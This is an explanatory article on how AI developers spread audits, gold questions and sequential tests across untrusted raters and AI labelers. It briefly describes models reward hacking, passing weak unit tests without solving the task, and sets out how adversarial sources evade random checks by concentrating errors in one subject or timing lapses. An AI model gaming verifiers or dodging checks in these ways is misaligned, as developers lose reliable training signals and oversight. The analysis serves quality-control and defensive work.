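# Allocating audits and spot checks across untrusted raters, contractors and AI labelers

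## Who supplies the feedback, how it goes wrong, and what a check is

AI developers train and evaluate their models on judgments that they buy or generate in bulk. For example, a paid rater marks the better of two chatbot answers, and a contracting firm delivers thousands of such comparisons. An AI model grades another model's output, and a program runs a piece of code and reports whether it works. Anyone or anything that supplies labels, ratings or rewards in this way is a feedback source. Some sources may be careless or hostile, and the developer can verify only a small share of what they deliver, so it has to decide which sources and which labels to check. That choice can greatly affect how much bad work a given number of checks uncovers.

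### From judgments to a training signal

The classic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps. First, the developer trains a language model to follow instructions. Second, raters compare pairs of answers, and the developer uses their choices to fit a reward model, which gives any answer a single numerical score, r. This usually follows the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The developer adjusts r to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. Third, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more common. A mislabeled comparison therefore harms the language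 model indirectly, by distorting the score it learns to maximise.

Contractors read real users' ChatGPT conversations and rate the chatbot's replies for faults such as flattery to help improve OpenAI's models, as Cox (2026) revealed in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*.

An AI labeler can take the rater's place. In Anthropic's constitutional AI method, a model reads two answers alongside a principle from a written list and picks the answer that fits the principle better. For tasks with no clear right answer, an AI judge can score each response against a rubric, a set of criteria specific to that prompt. When a right answer does exist, developers can use an automated verifier, a program that rewards the model whenever its code passes a set of unit tests or its result matches the known solution.

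Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data have high noise and low bias, while AI data have low noise and high bias. This matters for checking because different human raters make different mistakes, which partly cancel out, while a single AI labeler can repeat the same mistake across everything it labels.

### Why most labels go unchecked

For an audit budget, the main difference between human and AI labels is price. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, and an AI label costs less than a cent. If a human audit costs the same as a human label, auditing everything would double the cost of human labels and multiply the cost of AI labels by at least a hundred. *HRLAIF* (2024), an earlier study of AI labeling, found a similar gap, with annotation of one prompt and nine responses costing about ¥150 when done by people and ¥0.35 when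 done by a model.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, assembled 40 million preference pairs for training reward models. People helped annotate only the first stage of roughly one million pairs, and AI models labeled some of those too, so people verified at most about one pair in forty. The resulting 8-billion-parameter reward model still beat every earlier open one on all seven benchmarks the team used. This may be partly because each round focused effort on pairs resembling those the current reward model had got wrong.

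Qualified reviewers are also scarce. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports rates of $150 an hour or more for the lawyers, bankers and coders whom brokers such as Mercor and Surge recruit for AI developers. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026), a Chinese-language feature, gives Mercor's own count of about 30,000 professionals a week. On one Mercor project, each task took hours, and then another worker had to review it. Auditing a lawyer's label generally requires another lawyer, and no program can determine whether a financial analysis is any good.

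Software has automatic tests, but *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) points out that a model can learn to pass a weak test without solving the task, and the verifier will still report success. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reproduced the effect in a small simulated learning problem. During training, the share of answers the verifier accepted rose, as did the share of hacks, and the share of correct answers eventually fell. Only audits could separate the correct answers from the wrongly accepted ones, because nothing in the training record distinguished them.

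### How sources go bad

A careless source errs often, through low skill or low effort, without aiming at any outcome. The largest reported case is Bulba Experts, a program that the data-labeling company Scale AI ran for Google. Inc. magazine obtained internal documents about the program. According to Landymore's summary of the Inc. report, *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, contributors flooded the program with gibberish, false information and text from ChatGPT between March 2023 and April 2024. Former workers told Inc. that nobody verified the degrees the work required, that many spammers still got paid, and that some whom Scale caught came back through a VPN, which disguises a user's location. ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025) quotes a former contributor from the Inc. article as saying, "They had no authentication at the beginning."

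Scale rejects the account. Its spokesperson, Joe Osborne, told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that Scale had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before anything reached customers. The two accounts partly cover different stages, since the former workers describe the work submitted to Scale and Osborne describes what Scale delivered. Both could be right, and only the error rate in the labels Google received would resolve the dispute.

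Undisclosed use of AI is harder to classify. The work may be fluent and often correct, but the developer has paid human rates for labels that carry an AI's biases. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, published by 404 Media in September, that multiple contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for this. The projects can include more than ten thousand people, and one contractor said that "tons" had been caught.

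The contractors who review other contractors' work are told to avoid AI detection tools because they are unreliable. They look instead for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work, and they must not tell a rater which signs they noticed, since a rater who knows the signs can hide them. At Scale, by contrast, supervisors had been advised to run entries through a detector called ZeroGPT. Mercor, which hired two of Cox's sources, replied that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. Slashdot's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired For Using AI To Train the AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI declined to comment on the dismissals. The dismissals show that some raters use AI, but they are a poor guide to how many do, because a rater who edits out the dashes and waits a while before submitting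 would probably never be caught.

The evidence for deliberate sabotage is much thinner and comes from one anonymous contractor who has trained models for various AI companies. The contractor told Cox that they either choose at random or purposely choose the worst output, and that they were unsure it made much difference with hundreds of other people also rating. An adversarial source chooses its wrong labels on purpose and may adapt to the checks. By that definition, the contractor is adversarial on some items and careless on others. Both habits are crude, since anyone who often picks the worst answer will fail easy test questions. A developer should worry more about a source that labels honestly on almost every subject but lies about one. Neither Cox nor Landymore describes such a source, though it would also be the least likely to appear in a news report.

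Sources can collude by giving matching wrong answers, so that comparing their answers doesn't expose the errors. The Scale and OpenAI stories contain no proven case of this, but they do describe conditions that could make it easier. A former Scale manager recalled 800 spammers landing in one team at once, and a banned worker who returns under a second account can make answers match across accounts they control. Raters who paste the same question into the same chatbot will also tend to make the same errors, even without colluding.

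Early work can mislead a developer because quality may later fall or rise. It can fall for reasons as ordinary as fatigue. One Mercor worker in 科技迷M's feature, shaken by the sudden cancellation of an earlier project, accepted a job that began on a Sunday evening and worked until she had to sleep. Lambert notes that raters' preferences can also shift as they label many examples in a row. An automated verifier can become less accurate without changing, because the model in training produces more of the answers that the verifier wrongly accepts. Work from contracting firms sometimes improves instead. Lambert describes six-week contracts in which buyers expect to throw out more of the early batches, while both sides are still settling the instructions.

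### Gold questions, re-queries and audits

A check is any paid verification of a label. The cheapest to repeat is usually the gold question, an item with a known answer that the developer mixes, unmarked, into a source's ordinary work. Someone has to write the item and establish its answer, and the developer pays the source for a label that adds nothing to the dataset. The same item can then go to many sources. The developer learns about the source, but not about any particular label in the delivered data. A source that recognises the test items can take care over those and neglect the rest. A source that lies about one subject will do as well as anyone on gold questions about other subjects. Preference data add another difficulty because, as Lambert stresses, the chosen answer is often just the better of the two on offer. Many real items have no answer that could be treated as known.

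A re-query asks for the same label again, from the same source or a different one, and adds the cost of one label. Asking the same source measures consistency, so it cannot detect a fixed bias. Asking a different source exposes disagreements without showing who is wrong, and it misses errors that both sources share. Liu and colleagues polled several AI models, merged their verdicts and randomised the order of the two answers being compared. That helps against the quirks of any single model but would not remove an error common to all of them.

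In an audit, a trusted reviewer, meaning the person or process whose verdict the developer takes as the standard, examines a label that the source has already given. A spot check is an audit of a randomly chosen label. *HRLAIF* spot-checked its AI labeler by having human evaluators review 500 random pairs in each main category of prompt. Unlike a gold question, an audit directly checks a delivered label, but it is usually the most expensive check. Liu and colleagues' rules for their human annotators illustrate the labor involved. Annotators must use a search engine for factual claims and have code executed before judging it.

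Trusted reviewers also make mistakes. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that auditors may struggle to stay alert for the rare bad item when nearly everything they see is fine. Reviewers can also raise false alarms by flagging good sources as bad. Ticong (2025), in *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, describes publicly accessible Scale spreadsheets that marked workers as "high quality," "low quality" or "cheating," and other files that named contractors who were "mistakenly banned." Scale told Business Insider, which had found the files, that it was investigating and had disabled public sharing, but the reply Ticong quotes did not address the bans.

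### One budget, four aims

An invented example lets us compare plans. One hundred sources supply 1,000 labels each. The developer's check budget, the number of checks it can pay for in a period, is 2,000, or one check for every fifty labels. Ninety of the sources err on 5% of their labels, and eight careless ones err on 30%. The other two are adversarial. Each errs on 5% of its labels and also gives 20 deliberately wrong ones, all within one subject that makes up 40 of its 1,000 labels.

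| Sources | Labels | Wrong labels per source | Wrong labels in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 ordinary | 90,000 | 50 | 4,500 |
| 8 careless | 8,000 | 300 | 2,400 |
| 2 adversarial | 2,000 | 70, of which 20 deliberate | 140 |
| All 100 | 100,000 | | 7,040 |

The ordinary sources produce most of the errors because there are so many of them. The careless sources stand out, but the adversarial ones look nearly normal. Their overall error rate is 7%, although at least half of their labels in the chosen subject are wrong.

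How to spend the 2,000 checks depends on what the developer wants from them. If it wants to repair labels and its reviewer never errs, auditing 2,000 random labels would find about 141 wrong ones, while auditing 2,000 labels from the eight careless sources would find about 600. The second plan requires the developer to already know which eight sources are careless, and it leaves more than 6,400 errors in place. Discarding all the labels from those sources would remove 2,400 wrong labels and 5,600 right ones.

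Finding bad sources requires a different plan. Every source needs enough checks for the developer to tell a high error rate from bad luck, and once a source's status is clear, more checks on it add little. An even split gives each source 20 checks. Whether that is enough depends on the detection probability, which is the chance that the developer flags a given bad source under a given plan. This probability varies enormously with the kind of source. If the developer knew the two adversarial sources and their subject, 80 audits would expose all 40 deliberate errors. Without that knowledge, the developer should expect 2,000 random audits to find fewer than one of those errors.

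Audits deter bad work only if sources expect them. A rater who believes that checks are frequent and that failing one leads to dismissal has a reason to take care even over work that nobody will examine. A secret audit, however accurate, doesn't change anyone's behaviour until sources learn of it. To deter bad work, a developer therefore has to keep some chance of a check on every source and every subject, even where the record is spotless, and tell the sources so. Deterrence doesn't help with low skill, and it has no effect on a unit test.

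The developer can estimate the overall error rate only if it picks labels to audit at random, or at least records how likely each label was to be picked. Auditing 2,000 labels at random would usually give an estimate within about one percentage point of the true 7%. Auditing 2,000 labels from the careless sources alone would give 30%, and using that figure for the whole dataset would overstate the error rate more than fourfold.

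## How many checks it takes to catch a bad source

In the invented example, dividing the 2,000 checks evenly among the 100 sources gives each source 20. Twenty random checks will usually catch a careless source but almost always miss an adversarial one.

### The chance of meeting a bad label

Suppose a source gets a share q of its labels wrong, and a reviewer who never errs audits n of them at random. Each audit turns up a good label with probability 1 − q. If the audits are independent, all n turn up good labels with probability (1 − q)^n, so the chance of meeting at least one bad label is

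1 − (1 − q)^n.

With 20 checks, the probability that at least one finds a problem is 64% for an ordinary source (q = 5%), 77% for an adversarial one (7%) and 99.9% for a careless one (30%). To reach a probability P, the developer needs ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − q) checks. For P = 95%, that is 59 checks when q is 5%, 299 when it is 1% and 2,995 when it is 0.1%. Plant inspectors use the same numbers when they search shipments for pests, and the International Plant Protection Convention's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2008) tabulates them.

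The formula treats the labels as an endless supply. In a real batch of N labels, D of them bad, the reviewer never draws the same label twice, so every good label found makes the remaining ones slightly more likely to be bad. The chance of missing all the bad labels is then

(N − D)/N × (N − D − 1)/(N − 1) × …, with n factors in all,

and the chance of meeting at least one is 1 minus that product. For 20 checks on 1,000 labels the correction is negligible: 64.5% instead of 64.2% for an ordinary source. It matters more in small batches. If half of 40 labels are bad, five checks miss them all 2.4% of the time, and the simpler formula gives 3.1%.

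Detection therefore depends mostly on the number of checks and hardly at all on the share of the batch they cover. *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), a study of sentiment in comments about Bangladesh's July Uprising, inserted gold questions at a flat 2% rate. An annotator who labels 100 comments gets two gold questions, and one who labels 10,000 gets 200. If both err 5% of the time, the chance of catching at least one error is about 10% for the first and practically 100% for the second. The International Plant Protection Convention warns inspectors about sampling a fixed percentage for this reason.

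A developer can also base the number of checks on the harm it wants to prevent. The International Atomic Energy Agency does this when it verifies a nuclear operator's declared items. According to Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, the agency's measure is the probability of finding at least one defective item when there are enough defects to yield a significant quantity of nuclear material. The calculation works even against a deliberate cheat, provided the cheat can't predict which items the inspectors will pick. Suppose that 20 bad labels among a source's 1,000 would be enough to do damage. The developer then needs 138 checks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. For 100 sources, that is 13,800 checks, almost seven times the budget.

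Reviewers' mistakes change these figures. If a reviewer recognises a bad label only with probability d, the detection formula becomes 1 − (1 − dq)^n. The 59 checks needed at a 5% error rate rise to 74 when d is 80% and to 119 when it is 50%. If reviewers also reject good labels with probability f, the probability that a checked label is rejected is dq + f(1 − q). *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the “clean trade” of aquatic animals* gives the finite-batch formula with both kinds of mistake. When f is 1%, a source with no bad labels has a 75% chance of at least one rejected label in 138 checks.

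### What a clean record proves

If n checks find no errors, the source's error rate q could still be as high as roughly 3/n, at 95% confidence. This comes from setting (1 − q)^n equal to 5% and solving for q, since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − q) is about −q when q is small. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for series of more than 30 patients. At n = 20 the rule gives 15%. The exact figure is 13.9%, or about 139 wrong labels among the source's 1,000. If each check catches a wrong label only with probability d, the bound rises to about 3/(nd).

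The bound also applies only to the average error rate across everything the source labeled. An overall rate of 2% can mean 2% in every subject, or 50% in one small subject and 0% elsewhere, and a clean record on random checks doesn't show which.

All these formulas assume independent checks, but labels from the same evening tend to be alike, for example because the rater was tired. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) describes the standard correction for animals from the same herd, which multiplies the required sample by a design effect, 1 + (b − 1)ρ. Here b is the number of checks per cluster, and ρ measures how alike the members of a cluster are, from 0 to 1. With 20 checks from one evening and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 4.8, so the 20 checks are worth about four independent ones. Drawing the 20 labels from different days requires no extra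 checks and avoids most of this loss.

### Setting a threshold

One bad label is weak evidence against a source, because ordinary sources make errors too. In the example, flagging every source with at least one error in 20 checks would flag 58 of the 90 ordinary ones. The developer therefore needs a threshold k, and flags a source only if at least k of its n checks find errors. The chance of exactly x errors is C(n, x) q^x (1 − q)^(n − x), where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x checks out of n. The chance of a flag is the sum of these chances for x from k to n.

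| Errors needed for a flag, out of 20 | Chance of flagging a careless source | Chance of flagging an adversarial source | Chance of flagging an ordinary source | Expected false alarms among 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 77% | 64% | 58 |
| 2 | 99% | 41% | 26% | 24 |
| 3 | 96% | 16% | 7.5% | 6.8 |
| 4 | 89% | 4.7% | 1.6% | 1.4 |
| 5 | 76% | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.2 |
| 6 | 58% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.03 |

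A threshold of four errors is a reasonable compromise. It catches about seven of the eight careless sources and raises one or two false alarms. If the reviewer recognised only 80% of bad labels, the chance of flagging a careless source would fall from 89% to 74%. The choice of four also depends on ordinary sources erring about 5% of the time. A conscientious rater who errs on 10% of items because they are harder has a 13% chance of being flagged.

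Published rules often leave out this calculation. In *MultiWorldBench* (2026), a benchmark whose annotators judge video, the team inspected a random 20% of each batch and sent the whole batch to another annotator if more than 10% of the inspected labels were wrong. The strictness of this rule depends on the batch size. An annotator with 5% errors would have about one batch in twenty reassigned if batches held 100 labels, and practically none if they held 1,000. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which describes a large preference dataset, reports asking annotators to justify 28% of their choices in writing and removing those with continuous low-quality feedback, defined as two or more annotations. If a team applied such a count regardless of how many justifications it had read, it would be most likely to remove the people who did the most work. An annotator who writes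 a poor justification 5% of the time has a 26% chance of reaching two in 20 audits and a 96% chance in 100.

### Where the checks fall

No threshold in the table works for the adversarial sources. Their 7% error rate is so close to the ordinary 5% that any rule that often flags them also flags many ordinary sources. Distinguishing 7% from 5% as reliably as 20 checks distinguish 30% from 5% would take about 1,500 independent random checks per source, but each source delivered only 1,000 labels.

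Suppose the developer keeps the 20 checks per source but draws them all from the subject the adversarial sources are lying about. At least 20 of each adversarial source's 40 labels there are wrong. Twenty checks should find about ten of them, and the chance of finding fewer than the four needed to flag the source is about one in 100,000. The earlier plan caught adversarial sources only one time in twenty. If every source supplied 40 labels in that subject, the new plan would use the same 2,000 checks. It would also flag careless sources about as often as before, since their mistakes occur in every subject.

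This gain comes entirely from knowing the subject. If each source's work covers 25 subjects of equal size and the developer picks one at random, it has a 4% chance of picking the right one. Its chance of flagging an adversarial source is about 5.5%, barely above the 4.7% from spreading the checks at random. Narrowing the possibilities to five subjects still helps, because the developer could put four checks in each and flag any source with three errors in one subject. That would catch an adversarial source about 30% of the time and wrongly flag about 0.2% of ordinary sources.

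The International Plant Protection Convention makes the same distinction for pests. It considers targeted sampling valid if the only purpose is to find a pest and inspectors can identify the parts of the shipment most likely to have one. Otherwise it recommends statistical sampling, and warns that a targeted sample can't show how infested the whole shipment is. For an AI developer, the most likely places to find bad labels are subjects where a wrong label would benefit someone. But that is a guess about motives, and an adversary can make the same guess and choose a different subject.

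### Stopping as soon as the evidence is clear

A fixed plan spends all 20 checks on a source even if the first five labels are wrong. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced a method that avoids this waste, the sequential probability ratio test. After every check it compares how well two hypotheses explain the results so far, and it stops once one of them is far enough ahead. Applied to the example, it works like this:

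1. The developer chooses two error rates to tell apart, here 5% for an ordinary source and 30% for a careless one.
2. It chooses the risks it will accept, here a false-alarm probability α of 2% and a probability β of 10% of clearing a careless source.
3. It starts with a ratio of 1. A bad label is six times as likely from a careless source (0.30/0.05), so each bad label multiplies the ratio by 6. Each good label multiplies it by 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74.
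4. If the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, which is 45, the developer flags the source. If the ratio falls to β/(1 − α), about 0.10, the developer clears it. In between, it checks another label.

Eight good labels in a row clear a source, and three bad ones among the first eight flag it. A source with one bad label needs 14 good ones to be cleared. Across all possible sequences, the test averages about 12 checks for both ordinary and careless sources. It flags about 1.1% of ordinary sources and 91.5% of careless ones, slightly better than the 20-check plan on both counts. Checking all 100 sources takes about 1,200 checks, which frees 800 for other purposes. However, the test doesn't address bad placement and still flags an adversarial source less than 4% of the time.

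Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that if one of the two hypotheses is exactly true, no test with error probabilities at least as low as those of the sequential probability ratio test needs fewer observations on average. *The relative efficiency of sequential tests* (Doerks, Ekström and Wang, 2026) calculates the saving over a fixed sample in an idealised model where evidence accumulates continuously. With equal bounds on the two kinds of error, the sequential test needs 41% fewer observations on average when each error probability is 20%, 51% fewer at 5% and 58% fewer at 1%. The saving can never exceed 75%. With unequal bounds, it can shrink almost to nothing when measured under whichever hypothesis needs more observations on average.

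Sources with error rates between the two hypotheses are harder to classify. According to *Sequential probability ratio test* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, the test can need more observations on average for such sources than a fixed-sample test would. In the example, a source that errs about 15% of the time would take roughly 20 checks on average, and sometimes many more, because bad and good labels keep moving the ratio in opposite directions. A developer can set a maximum number of checks and decide on the evidence it has by then.

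*Optimal Stopping and Worker Selection in Crowdsourcing* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2017) builds such a maximum into a version for crowd workers. The algorithm re-queries workers to settle an item's correct label, so the two hypotheses are the item's two possible labels. After each answer, it either stops or picks the worker whose answer would most reduce the expected cost, which includes both wrong decisions and payments. The two stopping boundaries move closer together and meet at the maximum, which forces a decision.

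The tests used existing datasets in which many workers had labeled each item. In one, 164 workers had judged whether one sentence follows from another, with ten labels for each of 800 pairs. The method reached 92.1% accuracy with 3,438 of the 8,000 labels, compared with 92.9% using all of them. On bird photographs, it reached 85.7% with 1,253 of 4,212 labels, compared with 89.1% for the full set. Those totals include a calibration phase that used every label for the first quarter of the items. After that, the method needed about two and a half labels per item on both datasets. These results show that a few labels can settle easy items, but not that the method would catch a bad worker. It estimates each worker's reliability from the labels themselves, so workers who agreed on the same wrong answers could mislead it.

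### False alarms across many sources

Even a low false-alarm rate per source can make false alarms likely across a workforce. At 1.6% per source, the chance of at least one false alarm among the 90 ordinary sources is 1 − (1 − 0.0159)^90, or about 76%. On a project with ten thousand raters, the size Cox reported at OpenAI, the same threshold would flag about 159 people even if all the raters were ordinary.

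The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the chance of any false alarm that the developer will accept by the number of sources. To keep that chance below 5% across 100 sources, each test may have a false-alarm probability of at most 0.05%. With 20 checks per source, the threshold for flagging a source then rises from four errors to six, and the chance of catching a careless source falls from 89% to 58%. Getting back to 89% at the stricter standard takes about 36 checks per source, or 3,600 in total, with a flag at eight errors.

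A developer that can tolerate a few false alarms may prefer to limit the share of flagged sources that are false alarms. With a threshold of four errors, the even split flags between eight and nine sources on average, and about one in six of them is ordinary. With a threshold of five, the expected false alarms are under 4% of the expected flags. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sets the threshold from the results. For each source, the developer calculates the probability that an ordinary source would do at least as badly, then ranks the sources from smallest to largest probability. To hold the expected share of false alarms to 10% among 100 sources, it finds the last source whose probability is no more than its rank times 0.1%, and flags that source and all those ranked before it. In the example, this will usually put the threshold at five errors. This looser standard makes sense if a flag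 only triggers a second look, but the Bonferroni standard is easier to defend if a flag means dismissal.

Sequential testing meets the strict standard with roughly 1,300 checks across the whole workforce, compared with 3,600 under the fixed plan. Lowering α from 2% to 0.05% raises the flagging boundary from 45 to 1,800, which takes about two more bad labels to reach. The clearing boundary barely changes, and eight good labels in a row still clear a source. Ordinary sources therefore still need about 12 checks on average, and only careless ones need more, about 22.

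### How many gold questions are enough

Liu, Steyvers and Ihler (2013), in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, asked how many of a worker's ℓ answers should go to control questions, their term for gold questions. They wanted accurate combined estimates of quantities such as prices, and in their basic model each worker has a personal bias plus random noise of variance σ². With k control questions, the developer estimates each worker's bias and subtracts it from that worker's other answers. If r workers answer each real item, the expected squared error of the combined estimate is

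(σ²/r)(1 + 1/k).

More control questions shrink the 1/k term, but they leave fewer answers for real items, which reduces r. The best compromise is k ≈ √ℓ, or about 31 control questions in 1,000 answers. If workers also differ in how noisy they are, the best number rises to about 52.

The developer needs fewer control questions if it estimates the biases and the true answers together, because each worker's answers to real items then also help reveal that worker's bias. The best number becomes roughly ℓ/√n, where n is now the number of real items. With 100 answers per worker and 400 items, that is five control questions instead of nine. But this method depends heavily on the right statistical model. When Liu, Steyvers and Ihler simulated biased workers and fitted a model without bias, the joint method needed almost half of all answers to be control questions and still did worse than the simpler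 method. Their real data posed a similar problem, because the 155 students who guessed the prices of household goods all tended to guess too low, and comparing the students with one another could not have revealed that.

The square-root rule is a poor guide to catching bad sources. It takes about 20 checks to tell a 30% error rate from a 5% one, whether a source delivers 1,000 labels or 100,000, but the rule would raise the number of gold questions from 31 to 315. The rule also assumes that workers answer gold questions exactly as they answer everything else.

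For preference data, where gold questions are often impractical, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, preferably in a different session, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. At those rates, an annotator has to label roughly 200 to 400 items before the developer can judge their consistency. The repeats can expose an annotator who clicks at random, but not one with a fixed bias.

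## When to slip hidden test questions into a rater's work

Telling a careless source from an ordinary one takes about 20 checks, or about 12 on average with a sequential test. Most buyers of crowd labels instead make a fixed share of every rater's questions gold and dismiss anyone whose accuracy on those questions drops below a fixed cut-off. *Optimal Testing for Crowd Workers* (Bragg, Mausam and Weld, 2016) puts the usual share at 10–30%. CrowdFlower, then a major crowdsourcing platform, defaulted to one gold question in five and a minimum accuracy of 80%. Three research teams that bought labels for the same task, extracting relationships from text, chose 13%, 20% and 30% gold, with cut-offs of 67%, 80% and 85%. None of the teams described a way to calculate these settings.

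Recent projects use flat rates too. Khan's *How Do You Grade the Graders?* describes annotators who transcribe and translate calls to a health hotline in Mozambique. Each batch of 30 calls contains three gold ones, and Khan calls the pass marks of 85% and 90% "educated guesses." *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) put ten test items in every set of 50. Many researchers do no testing at all. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a survey of papers in which people evaluate long AI-written texts, found that only 6% used attention checks or similar steps to filter out poor data, and only 22% reported any quality-control procedure.

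With a flat rate, the developer keeps testing each source just as often, whatever it has already learned about that source. If one question in five is gold, a source that delivers 1,000 real labels also answers 250 gold questions, most of them long after its status is clear. For the 100 sources in the invented example, that would take 25,000 checks, more than twelve times the budget. A flat rate of about 2% would fit the budget but test sources too slowly at the start. A careless source would deliver some 600 labels before it had answered 12 gold questions.

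A fixed accuracy cut-off can remove good new raters and be slow to catch experienced raters who start guessing. Appen, a data-labeling company, has a setting that removes contributors if their accuracy falls below the minimum at any time, and discards all their answers. Suppose a developer applies an 80% minimum from the first gold question, with no preliminary quiz. One miss among the first four gold questions puts a rater at 75% or lower, so about 19% of raters who are right 95% of the time would be removed by that point. But a rater who has answered 95 of 100 gold questions correctly, and then starts guessing on two-option items, would need about 50 more gold questions to fall below 80%. If one item in five is a gold question, that rater would deliver about 200 guessed labels first.

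### Modelling a rater who may stop trying

Bragg and colleagues treat the timing of gold questions as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model for making a series of decisions about something whose true condition is hidden. The decision-maker assigns a probability to each possible condition and updates these probabilities as evidence arrives.

Here the hidden condition is whether a worker is skilled or unskilled, and whether they are diligent or lapsed. Every worker starts out diligent and has a small chance of lapsing after each question. A lapsed worker guesses at random from then on, which gives 50% accuracy on two-option questions. Workers can also leave at any point.

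Before each question, the software can test the worker with a gold question, give the worker a real item, or dismiss the worker and hire a replacement. A real item produces a useful label, but only a test shows whether the worker answered correctly.

The reward is 1 for a correct real answer and a negative number P for a wrong one. A worker with accuracy a therefore earns a + (1 − a)P per real item on average. The developer chooses a target accuracy a* and sets P so that a worker at exactly that accuracy earns zero:

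P = a*/(a* − 1).

A target of 75% gives a penalty of −3, and a target of 85% gives about −5.67. Gold questions earn nothing and use up the budget, so testing is worthwhile only when the rater's answer might change what the software does next.

In the default simulation, half the workers are skilled, with an average accuracy of 90%, and half are unskilled, with an average of 60%. The chance of lapsing is 1% per question, and the target is 75%. The table applies the model to one worker, with accuracy set to the average for the worker's class.

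| What has happened | Skilled and diligent | Unskilled and diligent | Lapsed | Expected accuracy on the next item | Expected reward for a real item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just hired | 50% | 50% | 0% | 75% | 0 |
| Four gold questions right | 82% | 16% | 2% | 84% | 0.37 |
| Then five real items | 78% | 15% | 7% | 83% | 0.30 |
| Then a gold question wrong | 44% | 35% | 21% | 71% | −0.15 |
| Then another gold question right | 55% | 29% | 16% | 75% | 0.00 |
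| Or another gold question wrong | 15% | 48% | 37% | 61% | −0.57 |

The fourth row shows how an update works. Before the miss, the three probabilities are 0.777, 0.153 and 0.070. The software multiplies each by the chance that a worker of that kind would get the question wrong, which is 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The results are 0.078, 0.061 and 0.035, which add up to 0.174. Dividing each by that total gives 45%, 35% and 20%. The 1% chance of lapsing then shifts these to the figures in the table.

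After a worker misses one gold question, giving them a real item next loses money on average, but it's still unclear whether they are reliable. Another gold question is then worth paying for, because a right answer brings the worker back to break-even, while a wrong one makes hiring a replacement clearly better.

### The schedule that comes out

In simulations, the software generally settled on testing new workers heavily, then inserting about one gold question in every six and adding more whenever a worker missed one. When Bragg and colleagues set the chance of lapsing to zero, the best plan was to do all the testing at the start.

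The later tests therefore serve to catch lapses. If 1% of diligent workers lapse after each question, only 37% are still diligent after 100 questions. Wald's sequential test doesn't account for lapses because it assumes that a source's error rate never changes.

The software has to estimate five numbers as it runs: the share of skilled workers, the average accuracy of each class, and the chances of lapsing and of leaving. In the simulations, it began with a fixed rule of four gold questions in every 20 and switched to its own plan between about a quarter and half of the way through a budget of 4,000 questions. It still earned significantly more than the fixed rule whether skilled workers made up 80%, 50% or 20% of the pool. At a target of 86%, however, losses during the learning period left its total negative, and only a version given the true figures from the start finished ahead.

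In the invented example, making one question in six a gold question would take 200 gold questions per source, far more than the budget of 20. If the developer uses 12 of those 20 early, the remaining eight allow one for every 125 real labels. A source that then began guessing on two-option items would deliver nearly 190 labels, on average, before it first missed a gold question, compared with seven or eight at one in six. The developer could do better by keeping the early tests short and saving later ones for sources that work long hours or have recently slipped.

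Bragg and colleagues model deceit much like fatigue. They intend the lapsed state to cover spammers who do good work until they think the testing has stopped, but they assume the chance of lapsing is the same after every question. A spammer who could guess the testing schedule would instead choose when to lapse.

### Results from recorded workers

Bragg and colleagues also tried the method on three sets of answers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Workers had been asked to match a phrase in a sentence to the right Wikipedia entry. The target accuracy was 85%. They compared the method with a rule of asking seven gold questions at the start and dismissing anyone who missed more than one.

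| Dataset | Policy | Reward | Real labels collected | Accuracy | Gold answers used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinWiki | Adaptive | 1,018.2 | 2,656 | 90.8% | 1,201 |
| LinWiki | Fixed | 481.7 | 2,895 | 87.5% | 962 |
| Rajpal | Adaptive | 1,214.5 | 6,867 | 87.7% | 2,018 |
| Rajpal | Fixed | 902.5 | 7,629 | 86.8% | 1,256 |
| LinTag | Adaptive | −439.5 | 1,253 | 79.6% | 2,746 |
| LinTag | Fixed | −1,251.3 | 2,842 | 78.4% | 1,157 |

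The last column is the budget minus the real labels, because every answer in the budget was either a real label or a response to a gold question. The adaptive policy used more gold questions than the fixed rule on every dataset, because it dismissed workers more readily and each replacement needed testing. The gain came from dismissing poor raters sooner, so these results don't show that adaptive testing needs fewer checks.

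The adaptive policy's reward on LinWiki is 111% higher, but this depends heavily on the penalty for errors. The policy collected 239 fewer labels and about 118 fewer wrong ones, which raised accuracy by 3.3 percentage points. A developer who cares less about errors than the penalty implies would benefit less.

The gain varied across datasets because the workers differed. On LinWiki, some inaccurate workers answered many questions, so dismissing them early prevented a lot of errors. On the other two datasets, the worst workers tended to leave on their own after a few questions. LinTag also had few workers above 85% accuracy, and every policy lost money on it. The adaptive policy lost the least, mainly because it collected the fewest labels.

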